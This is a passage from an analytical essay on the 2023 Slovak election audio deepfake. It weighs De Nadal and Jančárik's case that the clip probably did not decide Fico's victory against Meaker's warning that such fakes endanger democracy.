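The timing helped the clip, which appeared during Slovakia's "silence period" before elections, when the media may not discuss developments in the campaign. The rule dates from a time when most people got their news from newspapers and broadcasters. In 2023 it presumably made the denials harder for those outlets to publicise, while the clip circulated on the messaging app Telegram in channels that supported Šimečka's main rival, Robert Fico. Fico did not comment on the clip, but other prominent politicians shared it.

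Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine and oppose sanctions on Russia, won the election. Šimečka had been ahead in the polls, and The Times of London asked in a headline whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes".

Meaker had pointed out in 2019 that misleading political clips were mostly ordinary edits. The Slovak clip was also a clear sign that this was out of date.

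### Did it change the result?

De Nadal and Jančárik think it is "reductive" to explain Fico's victory by the deepfake. The result looked like an upset because exit polls had Šimečka ahead, but De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that those polls missed many of Fico's voters, who tend to distrust pollsters and are less willing to talk to them.

Another reason the exit polls are weak evidence is that they ask people how they have just voted, and by then the clip had been out for two days. If it had moved votes from Šimečka to Fico, both the exit polls and the count would have reflected that. A gap between the two suggests that the polls were wrong and doesn't show whether the clip worked.

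They also argue that Fico's message already had considerable support. Websites and social media accounts had been pushing pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010, first about Crimea and later about Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Energy costs and the arrival of many refugees had reduced sympathy for Ukraine, and 69 per cent believed that refugees received preferential treatment. Only 18 per cent trusted the government.

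All this makes it plausible that Fico would have won without the clip. It does not show how many votes the clip changed, and De Nadal and Jančárik give no estimate. One of their figures could support either side. Before the election, more than half the population believed false stories about election manipulation. A recording of a politician apparently planning fraud would have seemed credible to those people, and De Nadal and Jančárik say it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground" for it. But many of them were probably never going to vote for Šimečka, so the clip may have lost him few votes among them.

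They also don't think the clip was harmless. They are sceptical of researchers who play down deepfakes on the grounds that few people in rich countries see much misinformation. They argue that this research covers a limited range of countries, and that Slovaks trust the news so little that more of them probably look elsewhere for it. Messaging apps also make it difficult to know how many people a clip has reached. They also warn that a politician can share a fake and claim to believe it, a risk that gets less attention than the fakes themselves.

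So the claim that the recording swung the election is unproven, and the main evidence for it is poor. The claim in Meaker's headline, that such recordings are a danger to democracy, does not depend on who won. Somebody faked a candidate's voice and released the recording when the press was least able to respond, and politicians passed it on. The same thing could matter a great deal in a closer race. De Nadal and Jančárik cite Meaker's article only once, for describing Slovakia as a "test case", in a list of coverage they consider too simple. They do not accuse her of saying the deepfake decided the result.

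De Nadal and Jančárik do have an objection that applies to her headline. They argue that describing the new media environment only as a threat to democracy encourages governments to pass laws against misinformation that end up restricting journalism, and they say such laws have already weakened protections for independent reporting in Germany and Hungary. This is a reason to be careful about remedies, but it does not make the danger smaller. They themselves welcome efforts to legislate against harms from AI and want technology companies to do more about misinformation.
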